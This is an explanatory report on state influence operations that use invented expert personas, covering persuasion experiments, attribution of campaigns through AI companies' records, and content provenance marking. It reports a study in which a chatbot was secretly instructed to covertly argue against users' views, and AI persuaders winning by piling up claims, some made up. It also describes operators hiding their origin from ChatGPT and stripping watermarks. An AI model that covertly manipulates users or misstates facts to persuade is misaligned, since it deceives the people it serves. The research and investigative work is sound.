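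The warning mainly protected strong supporters of free markets, who were also the most receptive to the petition. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the overall result is only suggestive, and the German team found that the warning had almost no effect. However, *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, by van der Linden and colleagues, reports that a warning also protected people's estimates of the consensus in a larger American experiment with 2,167 participants.

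Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested two such strategies in three laboratory experiments with 887 people. Participants watched a mock television debate about vaccination against a fictitious disease. Warning them beforehand that a balanced panel can misrepresent the evidence reduced the influence of the vaccine's opponents, but having five defenders and one opponent on the panel, instead of three of each, did not. The participants were mostly students, so it's unclear how well a warning would work on other people.

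Warnings also become less effective over time. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) followed participants for up to 30 days and found that reminders helped them remember the warning and keep resisting misinformation.

A warning about fake experts teaches people to ask whether someone's qualifications are relevant. This works against a dentist who signs a climate petition, but an operator who invents an expert can give him the right qualifications. Readers would need to check that he exists, and most won't do that for an opinion column. A broader warning, to distrust experts they haven't heard of, would also make them distrust many honest ones. Cook and colleagues' warning at least did not have this side effect, since trust in climate scientists was almost the same with and without it.

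### AI that argues better than debaters

Language models could already write persuasive propaganda by the time threat reports started to describe its use. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao, Grossman and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3, a model from 2020, to write articles like those of real covert campaigns. Its articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals, and when people edited the prompts and picked the best results, they were as persuasive or more so. The DCWeekly study later reached a similar conclusion about a working propaganda site.

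Newer models can also hold a conversation, which makes them much more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people in Britain chat about a political issue with either an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far participants' views moved on average, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

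| Human persuaders | Preparation | Movement they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 | 4.6 |
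| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to a human's pace, about 50 words every minute and a half. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at a human's pace. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up.

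In a separate test, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

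The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the AI's success didn't depend on an advertised title. A title might still have helped, but the result suggests that an operator who can get someone into a long conversation needs a fake professor persona less than one who can only get them to read a single paragraph.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

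Getting someone into that conversation is the hard part. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to spend the next eight weeks arguing against their users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

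The researchers measured what share of people would have voted for a basic income of $1,500 a month. The eight weeks of covert persuasion changed that share by 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader scale of attitudes, the covert effect was just detectable at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

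Part of the reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never heard about the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news to the home page to create more openings.

But the rarity of covert persuasion explains only part of the tenfold gap. The researchers estimate that it moved the people who received it by about 0.068 standard deviations, which is twice the average for the whole group but only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot's covert mentions of basic income took up about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and people who received more covert mentions were no more persuaded.

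The experiment imitates a company that manipulates its own users. Most influence operations are run by outsiders, who don't have the advantage of users who have spent a month getting used to their service. The researchers also chose a subject on which people are unusually easy to persuade. However, they deliberately kept the instruction gentle, and a more aggressive chatbot would have persuaded more people and alienated more of them. Even the gentle version made users more likely to think it biased and less willing to recommend it.

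### What a paid reader hides

Researchers pay people to take part in experiments and exclude those who are inattentive. The first experiment by Cook and colleagues excluded 341 of its 1,092 participants for failing attention checks. An influence operation can't exclude inattentive readers, and most of its audience never opens the article. Laboratory effects therefore describe what happens after an operation has got people to read attentively, which is the difficult part.

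Credentials may also help an article get read at all. Suppose an unsigned post reaches 100 readers and shifts each reader's opinion by 9 points. If a false doctorate raises the shift to 10 points, the operator gains about a ninth. If a newspaper also prints the piece because of the doctorate, and 2,000 people read it there instead, the total shift rises from 900 points to 20,000, and nearly all of the increase comes from the editor's decision. An experiment in which everyone reads the same text can only measure the increase per reader, from 9 points to 10.

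Editors and officials may also be more impressed by credentials than ordinary readers are. They have to judge many strangers quickly, often on subjects they know little about, and Kumkale and colleagues found the largest effects in that situation. A credential can also be a formal requirement, as accreditation is for organisations that want to speak at the UN Human Rights Council.

The cases give mixed support to the idea that expert credentials make a message more persuasive. Small outlets evidently don't insist on credentials, since they published articles under the names "Alice Donovan", a self-described beginner, and "Ervin B. Hoskins", a freelancer with no title. Titles probably matter more at larger outlets and in government, but the evidence there is thinnest because few personas are known to have gained access.

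### Will AI make operations work better?

Those who expect AI to make influence operations much more effective can point to the contest with the debaters. A state that could once afford only a few skilled persuaders can now run thousands of better AI persuaders at once, in any language. Velez and colleagues themselves warn that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

The same two teams also give reasons to think reach will remain the limit. Hackenburg and colleagues note that pieces of content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. The conversations in their study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few strangers will give that much time to a political argument unless they are paid. Goldstein, speaking to Micah Hanks of The Debrief, similarly warned against assuming that a campaign works just because it uses AI.

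For personas who publish articles, posts and videos, the second view fits the evidence better. A model can improve an article but can't make anyone open it, and most audience figures in threat reports are tiny. The first view is more convincing for private messages. An operator who writes to an official while posing as a geopolitical analyst needs only one reply, and the false title could plausibly help to get it. The operator then has the long, willing conversation in which AI performs best. But the official would presumably be harder to persuade than a survey volunteer, since he probably knows the subject and already has a view.

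### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments went beyond a survey to compare an invented expert with an unnamed source. The label experiment compared messages credited to a barely described expert with messages that had no author, and the invented outlet was an organisation rather than a person. A persona with a face, a list of publications and a year of posts might earn more trust than either, or readers might not notice these details.

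The experiments also don't cover editors, producers or diplomats, or test the effects of repeated contact. A follower who has read a fake analyst every week for a year may trust him because he is familiar, and a one-off survey can't detect this. The chatbot study lasted long enough to detect such an effect, but its users knew they were talking to a machine. Almost all participants lived in the United States, Britain or Germany, while many of the personas in threat reports target Africa and Latin America.

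A newspaper could run a useful part of the missing test with a real author. It could publish the author's column online, show the author's title and biography to only half of the visitors, and ask both halves what they think of the issue. This would measure how much a credential adds to the column's persuasiveness among people who chose to read it. It would be harder to test whether the editor would have accepted the column without the title, because researchers would have to send editors pitches from people who don't exist.

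## Tracing an expert persona to its operators

Reuters showed in 2020 that "Oliver Taylor" was almost certainly an invention but, as often happens, couldn't find out who had invented him. Anyone can call a university to check whether a man enrolled there, but the proof of who wrote his articles is usually in a company's login records or the operator's own files.

### Four claims

In a complete attribution, investigators claim that the expert is fake, that one team runs the persona and the accounts around it, that a particular group employs the team, and that a particular state directs the group. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, and fewer people have that evidence.

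| Claim | Evidence used | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The expert is false | No record at his university, a stolen portrait, copied articles, a denial from the real scholar | Anyone who checks |
| One team runs the accounts | Shared hosting or payments, posts at the same moment, prompts for several accounts from one user | Platforms and AI developers; outside researchers see the public part |
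| A particular group employs the team | Login locations, company registrations, invoices, staff who name their employer | Platforms and AI developers; reporters with leaked files |
| A state directs the group | Orders, budgets, reports to officials, the source of the money | Governments, through interception and the courts; reporters with leaked files |

Doubts at each step of an attribution add up. Suppose an investigator is 99 per cent sure that an expert is false and 95 per cent sure that, if so, one team runs him and his admirers. She is also 80 per cent sure which company employs the team, and 60 per cent sure that a government directs the company. The chance that all four claims are true is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 45 per cent. A headline attributing the expert to a government would therefore be slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even though she thought each step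 likely.

This is why careful investigators attribute an operation only as far as their evidence allows. Machado and colleagues tied Indian Chronicles to the Srivastava Group but did not claim that the Indian government had ordered it.

AI has weakened some of the old clues to who runs a persona. Anthropic writes that the sophistication of a cyberattack no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because one person with a model can now do what used to take a skilled team. The fluency of a newspaper column is no longer a reliable clue either. But operators who use a commercial model leave a written record of their work with the company that runs it.

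### The Burke Institute, from social posts to a website

OpenAI found the International Burke Institute by following AI-generated social media posts. The people requesting the posts wrote their prompts in Russian, told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, and used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on users in Russia. OpenAI concluded that their accounts "very likely" originated in Russia.

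These clues aren't equally strong. Israel has a large Russian-speaking population, and émigré staff at an honest institute in Tel Aviv would probably write their prompts in Russian. They might also want to sound like native English speakers. But nobody in Israel needs a VPN to open ChatGPT, and the combination of clues makes Russia the likely origin.

The posts led to the institute's website, where OpenAI found a reference to "the Svetofor coalition" in an article about Germany. This was the coalition of Social Democrats, liberals and Greens, known as the traffic-light coalition (*Ampelkoalition* in German) because the party colours are red, yellow and green. "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, and an English or German writer would be unlikely to use it. Presumably somebody wrote the article in a Slavic language and translation software left the word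 untranslated. The people promoting the site had asked ChatGPT to remove clues like this from their posts, but the site's articles hadn't gone through ChatGPT.

The slip shows what language the draft was in, which isn't the same as where its author lived.

OpenAI found the copied articles by comparing a sample from the site with text elsewhere on the internet. The Migration Policy Institute published its paper in April 2025, and the Burke site's copy was dated 21 January 2026. OpenAI also traced the portrait of Kate Howell, the food chemist whom the site credited with the paper, to a 2017 speaker page. None of this required access to anyone's account. A student with a search engine could have shown that the site was a sham once the articles were posted, but apparently nobody had reason to look.

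The ChatGPT user who made the Telegram channels' logos is a better lead to the site's operators than the copying, which doesn't show who built the site. This user repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity. Someone who only wanted to read the channels wouldn't have needed regular summaries, so the most likely explanation is that a Russian-speaking boss or client expected reports.

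### What Meta found, and where both companies stopped

Meta used OpenAI's information to find the invented analysts in its own records. It also had evidence that OpenAI lacked, such as the payments for adverts, which the operators made mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Nothing else in the case involves Guatemala, so perhaps the operators rented somebody's payment account. Meta reported links to people in Russia.

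OpenAI and Meta named the same country, but their findings aren't quite independent because OpenAI told Meta where to look. Still, Meta used its own payment and account data, which could have pointed to a different country.

Neither company named a group. OpenAI also left open what role the real people in Israel had played. Meta's August report has a section on the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian public relations company behind the long-running "Doppelganger" campaign of forged news sites. It describes the Burke network elsewhere, as a separate Russian case.

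### What the leaked files added

Reporters named the SDA as the operator. On 8 October 2026, Šlerka's *International Burke Institute* (2026) reported that leaked documents showed the SDA planning influence operations as early as 2024. Two weeks later, Lyndell and Aronov's *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (2026) used SDA files to describe the agency's work in Israel, including "expert centers" that had no expertise. According to The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli "think tank" turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026), the files laid out plans for organisations abroad that would pose as independent research centres. The International Burke Institute became a registered non-profit in Israel in July 2025, five months after its website was registered.

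A joint investigation by VSquare, Delfi Estonia and the Israeli outlet Shomrim found a budget for the work. According to a summary on the Ukrainian site iPress, it allowed about $80,000 for the first six months, plus about 3 million roubles a month (roughly $37,000 at October 2026 exchange rates) for content, work with opinion leaders and accommodation. The first half-year could therefore have cost about $300,000. Meta identified $6,400 in advertising, which is about 2 per cent of that total if the operators spent close to what they planned.

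Contractors write plans to win money, so their plans deserve some suspicion. In one set of targets from 2023, SDA promised that after two months' work mainstream Israeli media would be discussing possible replacements for President Zelensky. But even a plan that exaggerates what an operation will achieve is good evidence of who planned it.

The same investigation linked the institute's founders to Aleksei Martynov, whom the Estonian authorities suspected of hostile intelligence activity. It also got a journalist who had spread the institute's material to admit that she took cash for it, according to VSquare's *Journalist Admits to Receiving Cash to Promote Fake Russian Think Tank* (2026). iPress reports that she later tried to retract the admission. The admission is easier to believe than the retraction because it was against her interest, though people sometimes tell persistent reporters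 things that are untrue.

The institute, by contrast, says it operates in Israel, publishes original research and maintains "an open-access library" of work by scholars of sovereignty, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*. A library might explain why the site was full of other people's articles, but not why a food chemist's name was on a paper about migration.

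The evidence that the SDA planned the institute is strong, and nearly all of it comes from leaked files. It is still unclear what each person in Israel knew. The Insider traced ties from the institute's leaders to activists, rabbis and members of the Knesset, but warned that attending an event doesn't show that a politician knew about a Kremlin connection.

The Insider wrongly reported that OpenAI had found that ChatGPT wrote the institute's published material. OpenAI had said that its models did not generate the site's articles.

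### Other ways in

Anthropic's investigation of the radio operation in Bangui started with a tip from INPACT, the organisation behind All Eyes on Wagner. INPACT had invoices for AI subscriptions and knew the people involved, while Anthropic had the prompts. According to Anthropic, INPACT's reporting also independently confirmed the identities of the people in the network. Outside researchers have an advantage in identifying operators because they follow a group for years and recognise its staff, while an AI company may see only an unknown user asking for radio scripts in French.

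The timing of its articles exposed the French network of about 70 fake news sites. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Dozens of honest sites carry the same agency report within minutes every day, so this timing is weaker evidence of coordination than it would be if newsrooms published at random moments. In that case, two articles published on the same day would appear that close together about once in 240 times.

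The operators had registered the sites' domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and in June and July had created most of the accounts that commented on the articles. This timing justified a closer look but little more. The sites also shared hosting, which is weak evidence by itself because a commercial host may serve thousands of unrelated customers from the same machines. But all the sites ran behind a single deployment whose identifier belonged to one account, and Anthropic used that identifier to trace them to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency.

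Anthropic could not confirm who was paying the agency. Many of the network's 318 articles about Congo supported the Congolese government, which suggests a customer with a stake in the conflict, but only about one in 28 of the network's articles was about Congo. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work.

Operators sometimes reveal who they are. Three Iranian users of Claude hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation. Their documents carried official footers, and public sources corroborated the roles of the people involved. One account led to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory. A hoaxer could have faked all this, but would have had to keep it up over many sessions in conversations only with a chatbot. This is unusually good evidence of state involvement, and Anthropic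 got it because the users talked to Claude as they would to a colleague.

Working hours are a weaker clue. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes people who posed as staff of three organisations focused on geopolitics. They wrote prompts in Chinese and were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. Taiwan and Singapore are in the same time zone and also have many Chinese speakers, so the hours exclude most of the world but don't identify a single government.

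### Sharing leads

Each of these investigations depended on records held in different places, and companies pass leads to each other. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, alerted OpenAI to a gang in Cambodia that was using ChatGPT for fraud, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). OpenAI then shared more signals with other companies and the authorities. Meta also uses GitHub, a public code-sharing site, to publish the identifiers of networks it removes, so any researcher can use them.

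Companies mostly publish things like domain names and account handles. Another company can search its own records for them, as Meta did in the Burke case, and an outside researcher can use them to find more sites in the same network. Neither can check how Meta decided that a network had "links to actors in Russia", because Meta keeps the login records behind that judgement private. It does so partly for good reasons, since the records contain personal data and would show operators which mistakes gave them away. But the public then has to take the claim about who runs a network largely on trust, unless a leak or a court case provides evidence. A US indictment eventually confirmed who ran "Alice Donovan", but most invented experts will never be the subject of one.

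Operators are also learning to avoid leaving links between their accounts. Meta describes an Iranian network aimed at Africa that used proxies and clean devices so that its accounts would have little in common. Another, aimed at Azerbaijan, gave each of its brands separate operators and devices. These practices would leave fewer shared logins for a company to find, although Meta caught both networks.

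### "Dark Clark" and the network it resembles

Much of the evidence in the "Dark Clark" case came from the operators' own progress reports, which let OpenAI read about campaigns that had made little use of its models. Darren Linvill told NPR that the operators were using AI as a shortcut, much as other people do, but "in this case it helped get them caught".

The reports helped much less in identifying the operators' employer. OpenAI could place the operators in Russia and suspected a connection to Politology, the former Wagner influence branch. Lautman explains that OpenAI suspected this partly because the operators claimed credit for activities that investigators had already linked to Politology, including the story about President Milei's dog collars and anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. The operators had also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner.

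Both clues could mean the opposite of what they seem to. These operators are known to have taken credit for other people's work, so they may have claimed Politology's stunts after only reading about them. People don't normally need to ask a chatbot about their own employer, though they might want to know how much the public had found out. OpenAI couldn't determine whether the same organisation was behind both.

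BlackSeaNews nevertheless reported, citing the researchers, that Politology had run the campaign, when they had said only that it may have. The difference matters because the SVR now controls Politology, and two Russian companies allegedly concealed its role in the funding. Anyone who accepts that Politology ran "Dark Clark" will therefore also conclude that an intelligence service impersonated a Peruvian education authority. That may well be true, but nothing published so far rules out that a contractor with no connection to the SVR sent the emails.

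### What happens after exposure

The Burke Institute's website stayed active after its exposure. New posts were still appearing the week after OpenAI's report of 25 August 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In October the site still listed Radim Polčák, vice rector of Masaryk University in Brno, who learned of his supposed role when a reporter contacted him. OpenAI can close ChatGPT accounts and Meta can remove Pages, but neither hosts the site.

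In the end, a prank apparently stopped the site, at least for a while. Within hours of The Insider publishing its investigation on 22 October, the site became a catalogue for men's underwear, with pictures of the SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, as the model and a "Boxer Sovereignty Index" in place of the old one. Nobody has established who did it, but the jokes at the SDA's expense make an intruder much more likely than the owners.

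The cases with invented experts compare as follows.

| Case | False identity exposed | Operator named | Reach cut | Stayed cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute | Yes | Only "Russia" from the companies; the SDA from leaked files | Partly: Meta removed its accounts, the website stayed up | No, until somebody defaced the site |
| "Dark Clark" | Yes | Only "Russia"; Politology suspected | Little to cut: the hoax had already run in the press | Not known |
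| "Bogus Bylines" | Yes, all seven | A commercial operator, not identified | Partly: Middle East Monitor removed author pages, Daily Kos posts stayed up | Not known |
| French news network | Yes | LKM Company; client unknown | Anthropic banned the operator before the sites had built an audience | Not known |

Investigators did best at exposing the false identities, which are also what operators can replace most easily. Creating another persona like "Ervin B. Hoskins" takes an afternoon. The French case had the best result of the four because Anthropic identified a company by name and address, and did so early.

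Operators usually come back after a disruption. Meta says disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". The Doppelganger campaign went silent on Meta's platforms in late January 2026, returned in March with adverts aimed at Hungary, and was targeting its usual French and German audiences again by late May. Its operators had meanwhile started several smaller campaigns that used different methods. The Russian marketing operation "Stop News" also returned after OpenAI and others had disrupted it, though it made far fewer images than before. According to OpenAI, VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, noticed the same drop after the companies published their reports.

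An operation may be less convincing when it returns, as the Iranian network behind the invented political scientist was. Doppelganger now mostly does without personas, and Meta says it typically blocks the campaign's adverts before anyone sees them.

Identifying the operator makes later removals easier. Since Meta attributed Doppelganger to the SDA in 2022, it has been able to remove new clusters tied to the agency as repeat offences, whereas a network with no known operator has to be caught afresh each time. In the first half of 2026, Meta removed several SDA clusters, including a set of sham local news brands whose Pages had about 1,300 followers.

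Sanctions have had less effect. The European Union sanctioned the SDA in July 2023 and the US Treasury did so in March 2024, yet the agency was planning new influence operations in 2024, and the Burke Institute's website appeared in 2025. Sanctions can freeze assets abroad and scare off Western suppliers, but they can't do much to a Moscow firm that gets its money in Moscow. Similarly, Meta reports that spyware companies came back after governments sanctioned them or opponents sued them, though they changed their names and the SDA did not. Sanctions may have made the SDA's foreign payments harder and more expensive, but no published figures show whether they did.

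## Marking AI-made content at its source

Investigators exposed the Burke Institute's operators months after its website went up. Some AI developers and platforms want to act earlier by marking content when a machine makes it, so that anyone can check it later. They use Content Credentials, which are signed records attached to files, and watermarks, which are faint signals inside the content that a matching detector can find. Both give information about where something came from and how it was made (its provenance), but neither can show whether a named expert such as "Dr Manuel Godsin" exists.

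### A signed record

Companies including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC started work on Content Credentials in 2021, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes the standard. A university could, for example, film a historian's lecture with a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera writes a record called a manifest, which lists facts about the recording, such as the device and the time.
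2. The camera calculates a hash, a short number worked out from the contents of the file, and adds it to the manifest. Changing even one bit of the video would change the hash, as *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) explains, so the manifest fits only this file.
3. The camera signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key, and a certificate names the key's owner.
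4. Someone trims the lecture in a program that supports the standard. The program signs a new manifest with a new hash and keeps the old manifest, so the file accumulates a chain of edits.
5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the latest manifest, checks the signature and displays the history.

An image generator can attach the same kind of record, with the name of the AI system in place of the camera.

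A successful check proves that the signer made these claims about this file and that nobody has since changed its protected parts. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard guarantees no more than that, and the check skips an "exclusion range" of the file where changes go unnoticed. The claims could still be false. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) states that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. A front institute could hire an actor, film him as its senior analyst with a certified camera, and publish the video with valid credentials.

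Missing credentials prove very little about whether a picture is AI-made. A screenshot is a new file without the original's credentials, and most platforms strip them from uploaded pictures, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats credentials as evidence only when they are present. The first consumer camera to attach them, a Leica, came out in October 2023, so nearly all older photographs of real professors lack them too.

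### A hidden signal

A watermark can survive some of the handling that destroys a manifest. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining SynthID* as a family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text.

For images, SynthID uses two programs, an encoder and a decoder, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025). The encoder changes a finished picture's pixels too slightly for anyone to see, in a pattern the decoder can recognise even after someone crops or compresses the picture. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, a company can add it to any image generator. The company has to decide how strong a signal counts as a detection and when the decoder should give no answer.

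A text watermark works through the choice of words. A language model usually has several reasonable candidates for the next word. A simple watermark uses a secret key and the preceding few words to divide the candidates in half, and makes the model choose slightly more often from one half. The division changes with every word, so readers don't notice the preference. Someone with the key can redo the divisions and count how often the text's words come from the favoured half.

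In 200 words by a human author, about 100 would land in the favoured half by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5). If 130 do, the text is more than four standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. A 20-word post with the same tendency would have 13 words in the favoured half, and about one human post in eight would have at least as many. SynthID chooses words by a more elaborate method, but its detector also needs enough text to add up many small signals. The signal fades if a person rewrites the text or another model translates it, because the new words no longer depend on the key.

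A detected watermark is good evidence that a participating company's AI made or altered the content, but it doesn't show who used the AI or why. A missing watermark could mean that the content is genuine, the operator used another company's model, or editing destroyed the signal. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) reports that the public SynthID site, which opened on 7 October 2026, can detect only images made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. An operator running an open model such as Qwen on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

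Watermarks and signed histories work well together. A watermark holds little information, but it can survive long enough to lead a checker to a fuller record stored elsewhere, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026). If the watermark and the signed history don't match, the checker has a reason to investigate.

SynthID has already helped expose fake images. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found the watermark in an image that went viral in July 2026 and supposedly showed the American senator Mitch McConnell in hospital, even though people had been sharing screenshots. EBU Spotlight's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* reports that European broadcasters used SynthID to debunk pictures of the American raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, hours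 before the White House released a real one.

But the tools have also made mistakes, sometimes because a chatbot misreported the detector's result. In January, The Intercept (2026) got inconsistent answers from Google's Gemini about a picture of a crying woman that the White House had posted. In July, Schenk found that Gemini was mixing up the results for different pictures, a fault since fixed (*Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat*, 2026). When Novak used Google's own tools to make a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, the McDonald's character, Gemini described it as a real photograph with Grimace added.

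A detector can also wrongly flag a real photograph as AI-made, which can hurt the person in it. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector reported five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, which the people who posted them denied. Google then updated the tool. A similar false alarm about a little-known scholar's portrait could make a real expert look invented.

### Real people, invented people and their portraits

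Both marks show how a picture was made, but they don't establish whether an unfamiliar analyst exists and has the degree he claims, which is what a reader needs to know.

| | Photograph | AI-made portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Real person | The food chemist Kate Howell, whose picture the Burke Institute took | A consultant who uses an AI tool to make a smarter headshot |
| Invented person | "Dr Manuel Godsin", with the face of a law student in St Petersburg | The Burke Institute's Instagram analysts |

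Even if every AI-made picture were perfectly marked, an editor could tell from the marks only which portraits in this table were AI-made, not which experts were real. An editor who relied on them would accept Godsin and might reject the consultant. A marked portrait is still a reason to look further, especially now that AI-made portraits have mostly lost the visual flaws that used to give them away.

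Marks also don't show who paid for the content. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that the American advertising firm Piro runs with Israeli money, published more than 100 AI-written articles within a month of its launch, apparently to influence chatbots' answers, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. An "AI-generated" label on each article would have been accurate but would not have told readers about the Israeli funding.

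### What happens when somebody posts a marked file

Content Credentials are only useful on social media if platforms keep them or show a label based on them. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes an October 2025 test in which reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and posted it on eight platforms. Before posting, they confirmed that the file contained credentials with the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". All eight platforms removed the credentials, and only YouTube displayed any notice, which was inside the video's description and didn't mention AI. One video is a small sample, but a platform that strips credentials from an ordinary upload probably does so routinely. The version of Sora for software developers didn't attach credentials at all.

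Larger audits by Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, measured how often platforms labelled AI content. For the first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 per cent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools.

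The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 new images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator reported the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. *AI disclosure on social media*, by the press industry's technical standards body, IPTC, explains many of the remaining failures. OpenAI and Google put the disclosure in a C2PA manifest, but they used different versions of the standard. Meta put it in an older and simpler metadata field. LinkedIn read manifests but not the older field, so it caught everything from OpenAI and Google and missed Meta's content. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret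 Google's more complex manifests. LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore each recognised content from two of the three companies, which would account for both scoring 67 per cent. Instagram apparently read only the older field.

This explanation is encouraging because incompatible formats are much easier to fix than watermarks are to improve. But the audits tested easy cases. Indicator's files came from major companies that had promised to mark them, and nobody tried to remove the marks. An operator can take a screenshot of a persona's portrait before posting it, or generate the portrait with a tool that doesn't mark its images.

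Labels may achieve little even when viewers see them. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, telling people that AI wrote a message barely reduced how persuasive it was.

### The rules now in force

Lawmakers have started to require that AI-made content be marked. The three most important sets of rules differ most in how they treat text, which matters for invented columnists because they publish in writing.

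| Rules | In force since | Main duties | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Developers make AI output detectable by software; publishers of deepfakes disclose them | Covered, with exceptions |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services add visible labels and hidden metadata; platforms check uploads and label AI content | Covered |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Large AI services add hidden marks, offer visible ones and provide a free detection tool | Not covered |

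The European Union's AI Omnibus, an amending law, gave developers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The rules require marking but do not prescribe a particular technology, so a voluntary code of practice gives companies practical steps for complying. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final code on 10 June, and the Commission later confirmed that it was adequate. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* explains that one part of the code is for companies that provide AI systems and the other is for those that use them to publish.

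Article 50 also requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Ordinary opinion pages do both, so a European newspaper that had edited and printed a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" would probably not have had to label it, however much of it ChatGPT had written. The duty to mark output also exempts AI that helps with standard editing without substantially changing what the user supplied. Much of what the Iranian team asked ChatGPT to do could arguably fall under that exemption.

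China's rules took effect first. They require visible labels on AI-made text, images, audio and video, and metadata that identifies the service that made the file. If a platform finds no metadata but detects other traces of AI, it has to label the post as suspected AI content. An AI service can give a user a copy without the visible label on request, as long as the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a record of the request for at least six months.

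California's law applies to AI services with more than a million monthly users or visitors. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that state authorities can seek penalties but private citizens can't sue under it. National Law Review confirms that the disclosure duties cover images, video and audio but not text. From 1 January 2027, the bill on the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* page will require large platforms to detect provenance data in the content people post. That should address the worst failure in the audits, but only for files whose marks are still intact when posted. Makers of cameras and other recording devices get new duties in 2028.

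These laws work through companies that have customers and assets to lose. Covert operators already break platforms' rules and won't label their fakes just because Article 50 requires it. The laws can still make their work harder if AI services add the mark automatically. That would catch careless operators, though careful ones will move to models that leave the mark out.

### Detectors for AI text

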